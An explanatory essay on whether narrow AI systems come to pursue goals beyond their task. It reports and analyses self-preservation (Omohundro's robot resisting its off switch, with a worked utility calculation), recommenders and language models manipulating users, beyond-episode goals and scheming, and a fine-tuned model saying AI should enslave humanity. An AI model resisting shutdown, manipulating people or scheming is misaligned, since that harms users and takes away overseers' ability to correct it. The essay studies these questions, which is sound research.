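Language models go through several stages of training, so the finding that early preferences survive later stages could matter for them. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small language model to show one way this can happen. They first trained it to imitate two characters. "Alice" correctly answered questions with the label A and refused those with the label B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The questions themselves were identical. After this stage, the model imitated each character about half the time.

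The researchers then used reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A. After this, the model acted as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Reinforcement learning had selected one of the model's two existing policies, including that policy's behaviour on questions not used in this training.

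Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse what happens when two policies earn equally high reward. Suppose a model follows policy X with probability 0.3 and policy Y with probability 0.2, both of which earn 1 point, and otherwise follows a policy that earns nothing. The average reward is 0.5. In their simplified model, each policy's logit rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage over the average, which is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for X and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for Y. X therefore pulls further ahead, so training can amplify whatever preference the model had at the start, even between policies that earn the same reward.

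The researchers planted these policies deliberately and do not expect natural failures to be so tidy. In an ordinary language model, nobody has a list of the policies that earlier training left behind. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) trains ordinary language models to follow one value at a time, measures how this changes their adherence to many others, and tries to predict the changes before training. This problem resembles the one that Brown and Young studied, although adhering to a value is not quite the same as pursuing an outcome despite obstacles.

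In these studies, the agents' preferences were far more regular than they would be if every goal compatible with training were equally likely, as the simplest counting arguments assume. Under that assumption, an agent trained on red crosses would have no particular tendency to prefer blue crosses to blue rings. Still, training did not guarantee the intended goal, and small choices about the input or the order of training could change which goal an agent learned.

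The predictions in the maze studies also cover only goals that the researchers thought to describe. Brown and Young's ten numbers can represent a preference for crosses over rings, but not a preference about anything outside the maze.

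## Could a chess program come to want anything beyond the board?

Step 5 of the argument from optimisation pressure is that a capable system will act on its goal outside the task it learned. This step is hardest to defend for a system that is superhuman at something very narrow. The best chess programs play far better than any person, but they receive only chess positions and can only choose moves.

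### The robot that resists its off switch

In a March 2008 talk, AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicted that unless people designed it very carefully, a chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

Omohundro argues that a robot that values playing chess will try to stay on, because it can't play once someone turns it off. It will also want energy, computing power and other resources, because they help with almost any goal, and it will protect its goal from changes. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gives the example of someone who tries to make the robot play checkers too. The robot would resist, because it would then play less chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the argument about the off switch to a single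 sentence, which Omohundro said his nine-year-old nephew could explain to friends.

A small calculation shows what the argument needs. Suppose the robot gives each available action a the score

U(a) = W(a) + P(on | a) × F

and takes the action with the highest score. W(a) is its chance of winning the current game, P(on | a) is the probability that it will still be running afterwards, and F is the number of later games it expects to win if it is. Someone is reaching for the off switch, and F is 1,000. If the robot ignores them and makes its best move, W is 0.9 and P(on | a) is 0, so the score is 0.9. If it grabs their hand instead, it forfeits the game but has a 50% chance of staying on, so the score is 500. The robot grabs the hand.

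The same formula can be applied to a program that can only choose chess moves. If no move affects the switch, P(on | a) is the same for every move, so the second term adds the same amount to every score and the program picks the move with the highest W. It would therefore play the same way whether it wanted a thousand more wins or cared about nothing after the current game.

Omohundro limited his claim to sufficiently powerful systems, and he defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions in the world most likely to achieve its goal. A robot with an arm and a good model of its surroundings might qualify, but a program that outputs only moves does not, however well it plays. He also said that an intelligent system would treat any barrier to improving itself as a problem to solve, but a chess program can't try to get around a barrier it can't represent.

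In 2018, the Utrecht research project Responsible Intelligent Systems made a more sweeping objection in *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*. It argued that people define the space of options a chess program searches, and that the program's goal, if it can be called that, has meaning only within that space. It is therefore "impossible by definition" for extra computing power to make the program look for other ways to win, unless people widen the space themselves. For example, if people taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, it would not be surprising if the drone killed its opponent.

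The objection works well for a search that engineers wrote, such as AlphaZero's, which considers only legal continuations of the game. It works less well for what a network has learned, because nobody defines what the weights represent. But people do choose the format of a network's inputs and outputs, and this supports much of the same conclusion.

### What a chess network can see and do

According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero's network receives the positions of the pieces and a few facts relevant to the rules: the player's colour, which castling moves are still legal, how often the position has occurred, and two counts of moves. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) gives the size of the input as 14h + 7 numbers for each of the 64 squares, where h is the number of recent positions it covers.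 With eight positions, that makes 119 numbers per square and 7,616 in total.

The network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, gives the size of the move encoding as 8 × 8 × 73. The 73 options for each starting square are 56 straight-line moves (eight directions, up to seven squares), eight knight moves, and nine ways to promote a pawn to a piece other than a queen. This makes 4,672 options, most of them illegal in any given position.

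None of the inputs describes an off switch, and none of the outputs can affect one. Even if someone fed the network 7,616 meaningless numbers, it would return probabilities for chess moves. In the three-feature task, training didn't determine what the network would do with four of the eight possible inputs. But there is no similar open question about how a chess network would respond to an off switch, because no input represents one.

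A network can still learn about things that are not on the board if they affect what happens there. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, studied a network trained to predict the next character in written records of chess games. He trained a probe to tell from the network's activations whether a player's rating was below 1550 or above 2050, and it did much better than a probe trained on a network with random weights. The network seems to have learned to estimate players' skill because this helps it predict their moves.

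Such learning is limited, Drexler notes, because a system will lack any information that is absent from its inputs in both training and use. It can infer some things its inputs don't state, but nobody could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that involved no language. Game records contain information about the players' skill because stronger players make different moves, but the games AlphaZero plays against itself contain no comparable information about an off switch.

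### Can a narrow desire lead to a broader one?

Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue that AlphaZero could never turn itself into a general agent, one that can act in many different kinds of situation. They rely on a standard philosophical model in which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. They attribute beliefs and desires to a system wherever this helps to predict its behaviour, so in their view even a thermostat desires to switch on the air conditioning at a certain temperature.

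A desire is productive, in the sense used here, to the extent that it can direct behaviour in a diverse set of situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because it produces a desire to eat salad when the rabbit believes there is some nearby. AlphaZero's desire to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position is much less productive. It can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but no desire about anything off the board. By contrast, a machine that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible could come to want to beat AlphaZero at chess if it believed that winning would lead to more paperclips.

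The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The world can confirm a belief but cannot reinforce a desire. Looking out of the window can show me that it is raining, but it can't make me want rain unless I already have some desire connected with rain.
2. So an agent left to itself can acquire new desires only from those it already has.
3. A desire acquired in this way is never more productive than the ones it came from.
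4. AlphaZero's desires concern only the board, so no improvement in its chess will give it desires about anything else.

Jebari and Lundborg are arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that purposeful behaviour could emerge spontaneously from powerful search processes. They accept that people could build a general agent deliberately. They also describe Iron Ore AI, a machine that only seems specialised. It has a productive desire, to produce pig iron, but at first it is too unintelligent to do much about it. As it improves, it learns that there is ore under human settlements and starts planning to remove the settlements. They think nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake, but they leave a full defence of this claim for elsewhere and give no test for recognising such a machine in advance.

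Richard Ngo, lead author of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, replied that step 2 overlooks training. An agent can derive a new desire by working out what would help satisfy an older one, but it can also gain a desire through a change to the agent itself. A network trained to play the video game StarCraft starts with random weights and no desires. During training, the algorithm changes those weights until the network has something like a desire to win. If desires could come only from earlier desires, a system could never acquire its first one.

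Jebari and Lundborg allow that an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection, can give a system new desires. Their argument then depends on whether gradient descent counts as outside the system. If it does, the argument places no limit on what training might produce. If gradient descent is part of the system, the StarCraft network is a counterexample to step 2. Ngo considers the choice arbitrary, since we could equally well describe a network and its training algorithm as one system or two.

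Step 4 is also harder to establish than it looks. Jebari and Lundborg say that if AlphaZero wanted to win chess matches, it would try to persuade people to play against it, given adequate beliefs about the world. But AlphaZero has no beliefs about people, so it would choose the same moves whether it wanted to win matches or only to arrange pieces on a digital board. We therefore can't infer which desire it has from its failure to recruit opponents. We can be much more confident that its inputs and outputs are narrow than that its desires are narrow.

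Some of Jebari and Lundborg's other examples depend on how a particular system was trained or built. One comes from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which a computer controls a character in a maze and earns a reward when the character saves sheep. The character can't save them if a wolf kills it. Tegmark says the computer comes to want to preserve the character's life. Jebari and Lundborg reply that it has only learned a sequence of moves that scores well, and would not avoid a different predator. Putting one in the maze would test this. The result would probably depend on how varied the training was, since Langosco and colleagues found that varied levels taught the CoinRun agent to deal with obstacles in layouts it had never seen.

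They also consider the objection that a robot lawnmower might learn that sticks get in its way and come to want to remove the tree that drops them. They answer that real machines have much more specific desires. A robot vacuum cleaner, for instance, might only want to turn in a random direction when it bumps into something. Ngo would rather say that such a machine has no desires, because a definition this permissive would let us say that a rock desires to behave like a rock.

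Part of the argument still holds for a network whose training has ended. Its weights no longer change, so it can only act on what they already contain. Giving AlphaZero more time to search makes it consider more continuations of the game, but cannot give it a goal outside the game. A network with a memory can change its behaviour after training, as the two-lever network did, but it does so in a way it learned during training. If developers train the network again, this no longer holds, and its future goals depend partly on what the new training rewards.

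### An argument about whether chess programs have goals

Current debates still echo Omohundro's example. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a LessWrong post, responds to *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. The post calls it odd to say that a chess bot is trying to win, because the bot gets no reward for winning once training is over. Nor does the bot object to an opponent's illegal moves, bait weaker players into mistakes, or look for more games to win.

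According to one argument, a chess bot chooses legal moves that optimise winning or some proxy for it, but many goals would lead to the same moves, and only a few of them would look like trying to win in the wider world. Training on chess has no way to favour those few. On this view, any neurons the bot used to consider the real world would also waste computing power, because it would not be using them to consider chess moves.

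Some of these observations are weaker evidence than others. A network can pursue an outcome without being rewarded for it, so the lack of reward after training doesn't show that the bot has no goal. The post also says the bot doesn't know that the boards it sees come from the same game, but AlphaZero's input usually includes several recent positions.

Whether the claim about baiting holds depends on what a bot's training rewards. The developers of Leela Chess Zero run versions that start the game without a knight, a rook or a queen. A strong engine would almost certainly beat these bots, so they have to win by getting people to make mistakes. *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes how the network became much stronger at playing without a knight after fine-tuning on games against an engine that imitates strong human players. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, written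 by a project member, explains that testing also relies mainly on such opponents. The bots set problems for fallible opponents, but only with chess moves. This fits the post's broader argument that a bot learns only the ways of winning that its training rewards.

A MIRI employee who worked on *The Problem* replied that they had never heard anyone say that enough optimisation would make a chess bot dangerous. The essay used chess to show that AI can beat people at a cognitive task and pursue one goal throughout a long game. The employee agreed that chess systems are safe, but said this is because they have a very small range of possible actions, "not because they aren't pursuing goals". If a system has few possible outputs, people can list them all in advance and check whether any could kill everyone, but a general system has too many to check one by one.

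For AlphaZero, this would mean checking 4,672 moves, which is few enough to be practical. The moves are safe because each one only changes a chess position. Having few possible outputs does not by itself make a system safe, since a system with only two would be dangerous if one of them launched a missile.

The post's author responded that the narrowness of the training environment matters more than the number of possible outputs. A language model can output any text, but the author expected that chess training would not make it prefer chess or want to win, because training would reward neither. This question matters more for language models, some of which have cheated to win at chess, than for AlphaZero, whose training environment and outputs are both narrow.

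Much of the disagreement is about the word "goal". The post's author calls a system goal-oriented only if a simple description of what it is after predicts its behaviour in the real world as well as on the board. The MIRI employee was content to say that a chess program pursues a win within its domain, which is a goal in the behavioural sense. Both expect the same behaviour from a chess program, but they disagree about what its success implies for more general systems.

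Even on the board, assuming that a program is trying to win can be a poor guide to what it will do. Researchers trained an adversary that reliably beats KataGo, a superhuman Go program. One member of the team, a novice at Go, easily beat the adversary, according to *Human games*. The adversary wins by exploiting a subtle weakness in KataGo, not by being good at Go in general. KataGo's failure looks like a lapse in skill and gives no reason to think it was pursuing anything other than winning.

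### Does optimisation remove unneeded abilities?

Drexler made a fuller version of the argument about wasted neurons in 2019. He argues that if a task is bounded, stronger optimisation can remove abilities that the task doesn't need, just as optimising a car for racing makes it worse at carrying passengers. He writes that optimised components of AI systems will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This differs from the common view that stronger optimisation makes AI systems more dangerous by making them more capable.

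The argument has two main conditions. The objective must be limited in space, time and scope, so that distant or later effects add nothing to a system's score. There must also be a cost for using resources, and Drexler would like one for unwanted side effects too. Suppose developers score a chess network by

J = w − c × k

where w is the percentage of games it wins, k is the number of weights it uses, in thousands, and c is the cost per thousand. A part of the network that uses 5,000 weights to model something irrelevant to chess adds nothing to w. If c is 0.1, removing this part raises the score by 0.5. If c is 0, removing it makes no difference, so there is no pressure to do so. And if the part also helps the network win an extra 1% of games, it is worth keeping even when c is 0.1.

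AlphaZero's training objective is bounded. It scores the network on the moves and result of one game at a time, so winning a later game doesn't improve the score for the current one. The network could still learn a goal that extends to later games, because such a goal could produce the same moves. But that goal wouldn't improve the network's score, and representing later games would take up weights.

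It is less clear that those weights have a real cost. Developers choose the size of a network before training, and running it costs the same whatever the weights do. The main cost is that weights with another use are not improving the network's chess, which matters as long as it has more to learn about chess. AlphaZero's training objective also contains a small penalty on the weights themselves:

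loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the result of the game, z, with the network's prediction, v. The second compares the network's move probabilities, p, with those from the search, π. The third adds up the squares of all the weights and multiplies the total by a small number, c.

If a weight has no effect on the network's outputs, only the third term acts on it, and each gradient step multiplies it by 1 − 2ηc, where η is the step size. If η is 0.1 and c is 0.0001, the weight shrinks to about 14% of its original size over 100,000 steps. So training gradually erases parts of the network that don't affect its outputs.

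Neither of these costs would remove an ability that helps with chess and could also be useful elsewhere, such as a general method for comparing plans. Drexler's claim allows for this, since he says only that a system will not do things that are both costly and irrelevant to its objectives. But a chess network could use such a method only to plan in chess, and the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues and Cruz found concerned future moves on the board. The network's lack of information about anything else therefore seems a stronger reason than the cost of weights to expect it to stay limited to chess.

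Developers don't always penalise spare abilities. Drexler wrote that an efficient text-translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but people now often translate with large language models that can also write programs and plan journeys. Training one broad model can be cheaper than training a separate one for each task, so economic pressure sometimes favours spare abilities. These models aren't counterexamples to Drexler's argument, because their developers didn't optimise them for translation alone. But the argument applies only where developers choose a narrow objective and penalise spare capacity, and Drexler presents such penalties as something developers can set to shape a system.

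### Bigger networks, longer training and wider inputs

A commenter on *Chess bots do not have goals* cited an estimate that AlphaGo had only 8.2 million parameters, and doubted that a complex picture of the world would fit. A much larger network would have room for one and would lose less chess skill by storing it, so the argument about wasted neurons gets weaker as networks grow. But extra capacity doesn't give a network any information about the world. Drexler says that missing information limits systems at every level of intelligence, and the post predicts no change however deep the network is.

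Whether Omohundro's argument applies to larger chess networks depends on what "sufficiently powerful" means. If it means strong at chess, the record counts against him. Chess programs had already overtaken the best human players when he gave his talk and have become much stronger since, but none is known to have resisted being switched off. If it means able to model the wider world and act in it, making a chess network larger doesn't make it more powerful in that sense.

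Longer training on chess alone also seems unlikely to give a network wider goals. Ngo thinks a system could develop general agency during training if its environment were complex enough. A program that plays against itself faces stronger opponents over time, but the rules and the kinds of input never change. And as its play gets closer to perfect, it makes fewer mistakes, so training changes the network less.

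Giving a network more kinds of input makes more difference, because it changes what the network can learn about. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a model that imitates human players and receives both players' ratings and the time limit along with the moves. Allie represents each rating as a mixture of a "weak" signal and a "strong" one. For a rating of k, the weak signal's share is (3000 − k)/2500, so a rating of 1750 is half of each. Allie can use this information to play like someone of a given strength, but the information gives it no way to affect anything except the game.

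The disagreement matters in practice when a system's range of outputs also widens. The MIRI employee's reason for thinking chess programs safe no longer applies once a system can do too many things for people to check. The post's author would still ask what the training rewarded. Drexler would ask whether the objective was still bounded and whether unneeded abilities were still a disadvantage.

A finished chess network could not defend itself with a robot arm attached later, because it would never have learned to use the arm. But suppose a robot with a camera and an arm learned chess by playing people who tried to switch it off during 10% of games, and each interrupted game counted as a loss. Blocking half of these attempts could raise its share of wins by up to five percentage points. The objective would still concern only the current game, so setting F to zero in the earlier formula would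 not remove the robot's reason to guard the switch. If interrupted games were not counted, the robot could raise its share of wins by guarding the switch when it was winning and pressing it when it was losing.

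## Can training reward a narrow system for changing the world outside its task?

A robot that loses points for interrupted games can score higher by guarding its off switch. A system without a body can also affect its score if people act on its outputs. A published forecast of a bank run can help to start one, and a recommended video can change what its viewer wants to watch next. Training rewards such effects only if they raise the system's score. AlphaZero's moves affected nothing outside its simulated games, so its training could not reward such effects.

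### A forecast that helps to make itself true

Suppose a system's only task is to publish the probability, p, that some event will happen. People react to the forecast, so the event then happens with probability

q = 0.4 + 0.5p

Developers score each forecast by its squared error, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

One way to train the system is to record what happens and fit the next forecast to the records. If the first forecast is 0.5, the event happens 65% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.65. The event then happens 72.5% of the time, so the forecast after that is 0.725. Each round halves the forecast's distance from 0.8. At 0.8, the forecast matches the outcomes, so retraining no longer changes it, and the expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

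Another way is to try different forecasts in the world and keep the ones that score best. The expected error of a forecast, including its effect on the event, is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.4 − 0.3p

The expected error keeps falling as p rises, so training drives p to 1. The event then happens 90% of the time, and the expected error is 0.10. The forecast now overstates the chance of the event by ten percentage points, but it scores better because the event has become more predictable.

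Both procedures use the same measure of error. The first treats the recorded outcomes as fixed, so it makes no change at 0.8. The second accounts for the forecast's effect on the outcomes. A policy-gradient method that treated the forecast as an action would do the same, because the reward in each update would already reflect how people had reacted to the forecast.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a model stable if no other model has a lower error on the outcomes it brings about. They call it optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is measured after people have reacted to it. In the example, 0.8 is stable and 1 is optimal. They prove that retraining leads to a stable model if the error function is well behaved and the predictions don't influence outcomes too strongly. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends this to predictions that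 strongly influence outcomes, and shows that suitably adjusted retraining converges on the part of the outcomes that doesn't depend on the model.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of this research, distinguishes two ways to lower the error. Learning means predicting better in current conditions, and steering means moving the world towards conditions that are easier to predict. When p moves from 0.8 to 1, the two have opposite effects on the error. If the event still happened 80% of the time, the error would rise from 0.16 to 0.20. But the event now happens 90% of the time, so the error falls to 0.10.

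Squared error is not the only scoring rule with this problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) covers every rule that makes honesty the unique best policy when forecasts don't influence outcomes. It proves that for each of these rules, there are situations where only one forecast would come true and some other forecast scores better. If an event can only happen or not happen, developers can choose a rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like, but no rule can guarantee this when there are three or more possible outcomes.

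Training that gives no credit for steering can still change the world. In the example, retraining raised the chance of the event from 65% to 80%. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a bank for which forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would each be accurate if made. By their formula, retraining ends at 10% if it starts just below 60%, and at 90% if it starts just above. The forecasts greatly affect the bank, but this kind of training isn't biased toward either result.

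### How a change of training method can reveal an incentive

A system's outputs can also affect the data it later receives. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour auto-induced distributional shift. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer collisions. By their definition, an incentive to cause a shift is present if the shift would improve the system's performance. The incentive is revealed if training would teach the system to exploit it, given unlimited capacity and experience, and hidden if it would not.

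Researchers built two tests small enough that a system would almost certainly exploit any incentive that training revealed. In one test, a predictor repeatedly guesses two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if one of the guesses is above 0.5, the other number becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. The predictor can therefore reduce its later error by making a larger error now.

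The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. The researchers trained the agent only on its immediate reward, so they wanted it to defect.

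The systems almost never exploited the incentive when trained with ordinary gradient descent in the first test and REINFORCE in the second. The researchers then kept the same measure of performance but added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. The systems now often exploited the incentive, especially when the population was large and the replacements were frequent.

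One reason is that the comparison between copies can cover several rounds, so it includes delayed benefits that each copy's own training leaves out. But some populations failed even when the comparison covered only one round. A copy that always cooperates earns 0 in that round and one that always defects earns −0.5, because cooperators have usually cooperated in the previous round too. The cooperator therefore survives, although defecting would have earned it more in that round.

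Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward each action brings, failed in three of five runs without any population, with the agent continuing to cooperate 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so its estimates came mainly from repeated cooperation, which earns 0, and repeated defection, which earns −0.5. This could hide the advantage of defecting. Setting an algorithm to maximise immediate reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the system will ignore later effects.

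Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each copy of the system to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever copy of the system enters that environment next. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to near the level of ordinary training, although small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

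### Simulated recommender systems

The same researchers built a toy news service whose recommender was trained to predict what each user would click. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did. It also changed the mix of users faster, and their interests faster and further. At accuracies below 60%, however, it caused less change than ordinary training. Context swapping did not work here.

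The researchers wrote these reactions into the simulation, so users' interests changed under ordinary training too. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how easily real readers change their interests. It does show that changing the training method can increase a recommender's effect on its users even when its stated task stays the same.

Training can reward a recommender more directly for changing its users' preferences if the objective includes later engagement. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. In some regions of preference space, users chose less randomly, so a recommender could engage them more. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement pushed users' preferences strongly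 towards one region. A short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

The long-term recommender achieved a total engagement of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for the short-sighted one. But when the items users chose were judged by users' original preferences, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one scored 1.99. The long-term recommender got more engagement partly by changing users' preferences. When the researchers also rewarded it for items that suited users' original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations, its engagement fell to 5.28 and its score by the original preferences rose to 6.21.

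Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting where reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a similar result with Q-learning, also in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate vulnerable users even when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

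Training on a shorter period only partly removes the reward for influencing people, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. Recommending one scores −100 the first time and 100 each time after that, because Bob's preferences have changed. The total is 0 over two recommendations and 100 over three, so influencing him yields a net reward only if training counts at least three recommendations. They also prove that, in simple cases where a change in preferences is permanent, causing the change becomes the best policy once training covers a long enough period, provided the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than without it.

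Clickbait, by contrast, raises engagement immediately but makes users trust the service less, so a recommender trained on a short horizon will choose it, while one trained on a longer horizon may not. According to the same paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer training horizons. Developers who change the horizon may remove one kind of influence and introduce another.

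### What happens on real platforms

*Impatient Bandits* (2025) says that companies commonly train recommenders to predict short-term engagement with each item, then show users the items with the highest predictions. It describes an alternative for audio services that also predicts how strong the user's future listening habit with each item will be. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) rewards a system using signals from users' later activity, and reports that this significantly improved engagement and retention in long-running tests on live platforms. A lasting habit is a change in the user, so some developers now deliberately reward systems for changing people, at least in this mild sense.

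The evidence is mixed on whether recommendations change people's wider attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among users who had started with the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved views on policy and current events slightly in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. It had no significant effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other party. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following accounts they had discovered through it.

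Other experiments found no clear effect on people's attitudes. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested 8,883 people on a website that resembled YouTube. Making the recommendations more slanted changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the study can't rule out effects of long exposure. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that ranking posts by engagement selected more polarising ones. However, it also cites an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between parties.

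The result from X is good evidence that a system built to rank posts can affect political opinions, but it doesn't show that training rewarded the system for doing so. The algorithm may have promoted conservative posts because they got more clicks, and changed opinions only as a side effect that didn't improve its score. To find out, researchers could train two versions of a recommender, only one of them rewarded for users' later engagement, and compare how much each changed its users.

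### Goals within and beyond the episode

A recommender trained on a month of engagement might change a user's tastes in the first week to get more clicks in the fourth. Changing tastes goes well beyond the task of picking the next video, but it stays within the episode because training scores the whole month. *Scheming AIs* defines a beyond-episode goal as one that extends past the period over which training actively pressures a model to optimise. A within-episode goal gives no weight to what the model's actions lead to after that period. A model can have such a goal without any concept of an episode. For example, its goal might be only that its answer is honest, whatever the answer causes.

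The population-based experiments show that developers can misjudge how long this period is. Krueger and colleagues meant to score one round at a time, but the comparison between copies favoured behaviour that improved scores over several rounds. The training process as a whole therefore rewarded cooperating for the sake of the next round, even though this looked like concern for something beyond the episode.

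Carlsmith gives several reasons why a model might nevertheless come to care about what happens after the episode. The most basic is that goals don't have time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem might learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and it could still care about that goal after the five minutes are over. A model may also measure time in its own units. If it learns to finish tasks within 100 clicks, that limit doesn't restrict how many hours or days the clicks may take.

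A model might also start with a mix of vague impulses towards gold coins, later reflect on what it really wants, and conclude that it wants as many coins as possible over all time. Carlsmith puts less weight on this possibility, because people can do demanding work without such reflection, and those who do reflect often still choose short-term goals.

However, training does not directly reward a model for caring about what happens after the episode, and it penalises the model if caring lowers its reward. If the mathematics model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it would score badly, even if the letter made an eventual solution more likely. Training would then tend to weaken whatever had led the model to write the letter.

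Training penalises a model for pursuing reward in later episodes only if the model can give up reward in the current one to get it. Suppose a model can collect ten coins in an episode, or collect nine and leave one that will become three in the next episode. A model whose goal is to maximise coins across all episodes takes nine and scores lower than a model whose goal is to maximise coins in the current episode. If every training episode offers only the ten coins, the two models score the same and training doesn't favour either. Carlsmith suggests offering such trades in training and penalising the model for accepting them. He expects this to work best before a model understands that it is in training and can hide its goal.

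### Steering without an internal objective

The systems that steered most clearly in these examples were too simple to have any aim about the world. The forecaster whose forecast training drove to 1 could be a single number. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma had only one adjustable weight, which set its probability of defecting. It cooperated because training had kept the copies that did well, and it had no representation of the next round. Training can therefore reward a narrow system for pushing the world in a consistent direction even when the system has no internal objective about the result.

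To test whether a more complex forecaster had such an objective, developers could freeze its weights and change how people react to its forecasts. Suppose that when the system publishes a forecast of p, the event now happens with probability 0.9 − 0.5p, and the system has enough information to work this out. If it had learned only to publish high numbers, it would still publish 1, and the event would happen 40% of the time. If it aimed for a low error, it would publish about 0.6. If it aimed to make the event happen, it would publish 0. The event would then happen 90% of the time, but the system's expected error would be 0.90.

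Choosing 0 once could be a coincidence or the result of another simple rule. The evidence would be stronger if the system repeatedly accepted a lower score to bring about the same event, and did so under many reactions to its forecasts, including ones absent from training. That would establish a goal in the behavioural sense. To show that the goal was also an internal objective, researchers would need to find a representation of the event inside the network and show that the network used it to choose its forecasts. For example, they could alter the representation and check whether the forecasts started to promote a different event.

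One could test for a beyond-episode goal by offering the system a worse score now in exchange for more of some outcome after scoring ends, as in the coin example. A forecaster that knows only the records of one kind of event would have no reason to refuse the offer in order to hide such a goal.

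## What changes when a narrow task is taught to a model with broad knowledge?

Everything AlphaZero's network knows comes from chess. A language model usually learns a narrow task only after developers have trained it to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pre-training, and then to act as an assistant. Someone then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on perhaps a few thousand examples of one task, such as writing Python code.

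Before it is fine-tuned on a narrow task, a model with broad knowledge already has concepts of people, plans and crimes, and some information about itself. Ngo and colleagues asked GPT-4 two-choice questions about how it was built, such as whether human feedback changes its weights, and it answered 85% correctly. Fine-tuning can change behaviour without adding knowledge, just by changing when the model uses what it already knows. A small update may therefore affect behaviour in situations very different from the training task.

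### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported an effect of this kind, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. *Nature* published their study in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

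According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time, which the original rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original never did. For example, when asked for philosophical reflections, it answered that AI should enslave humanity. Because the researchers selected the questions, the 20% does not estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

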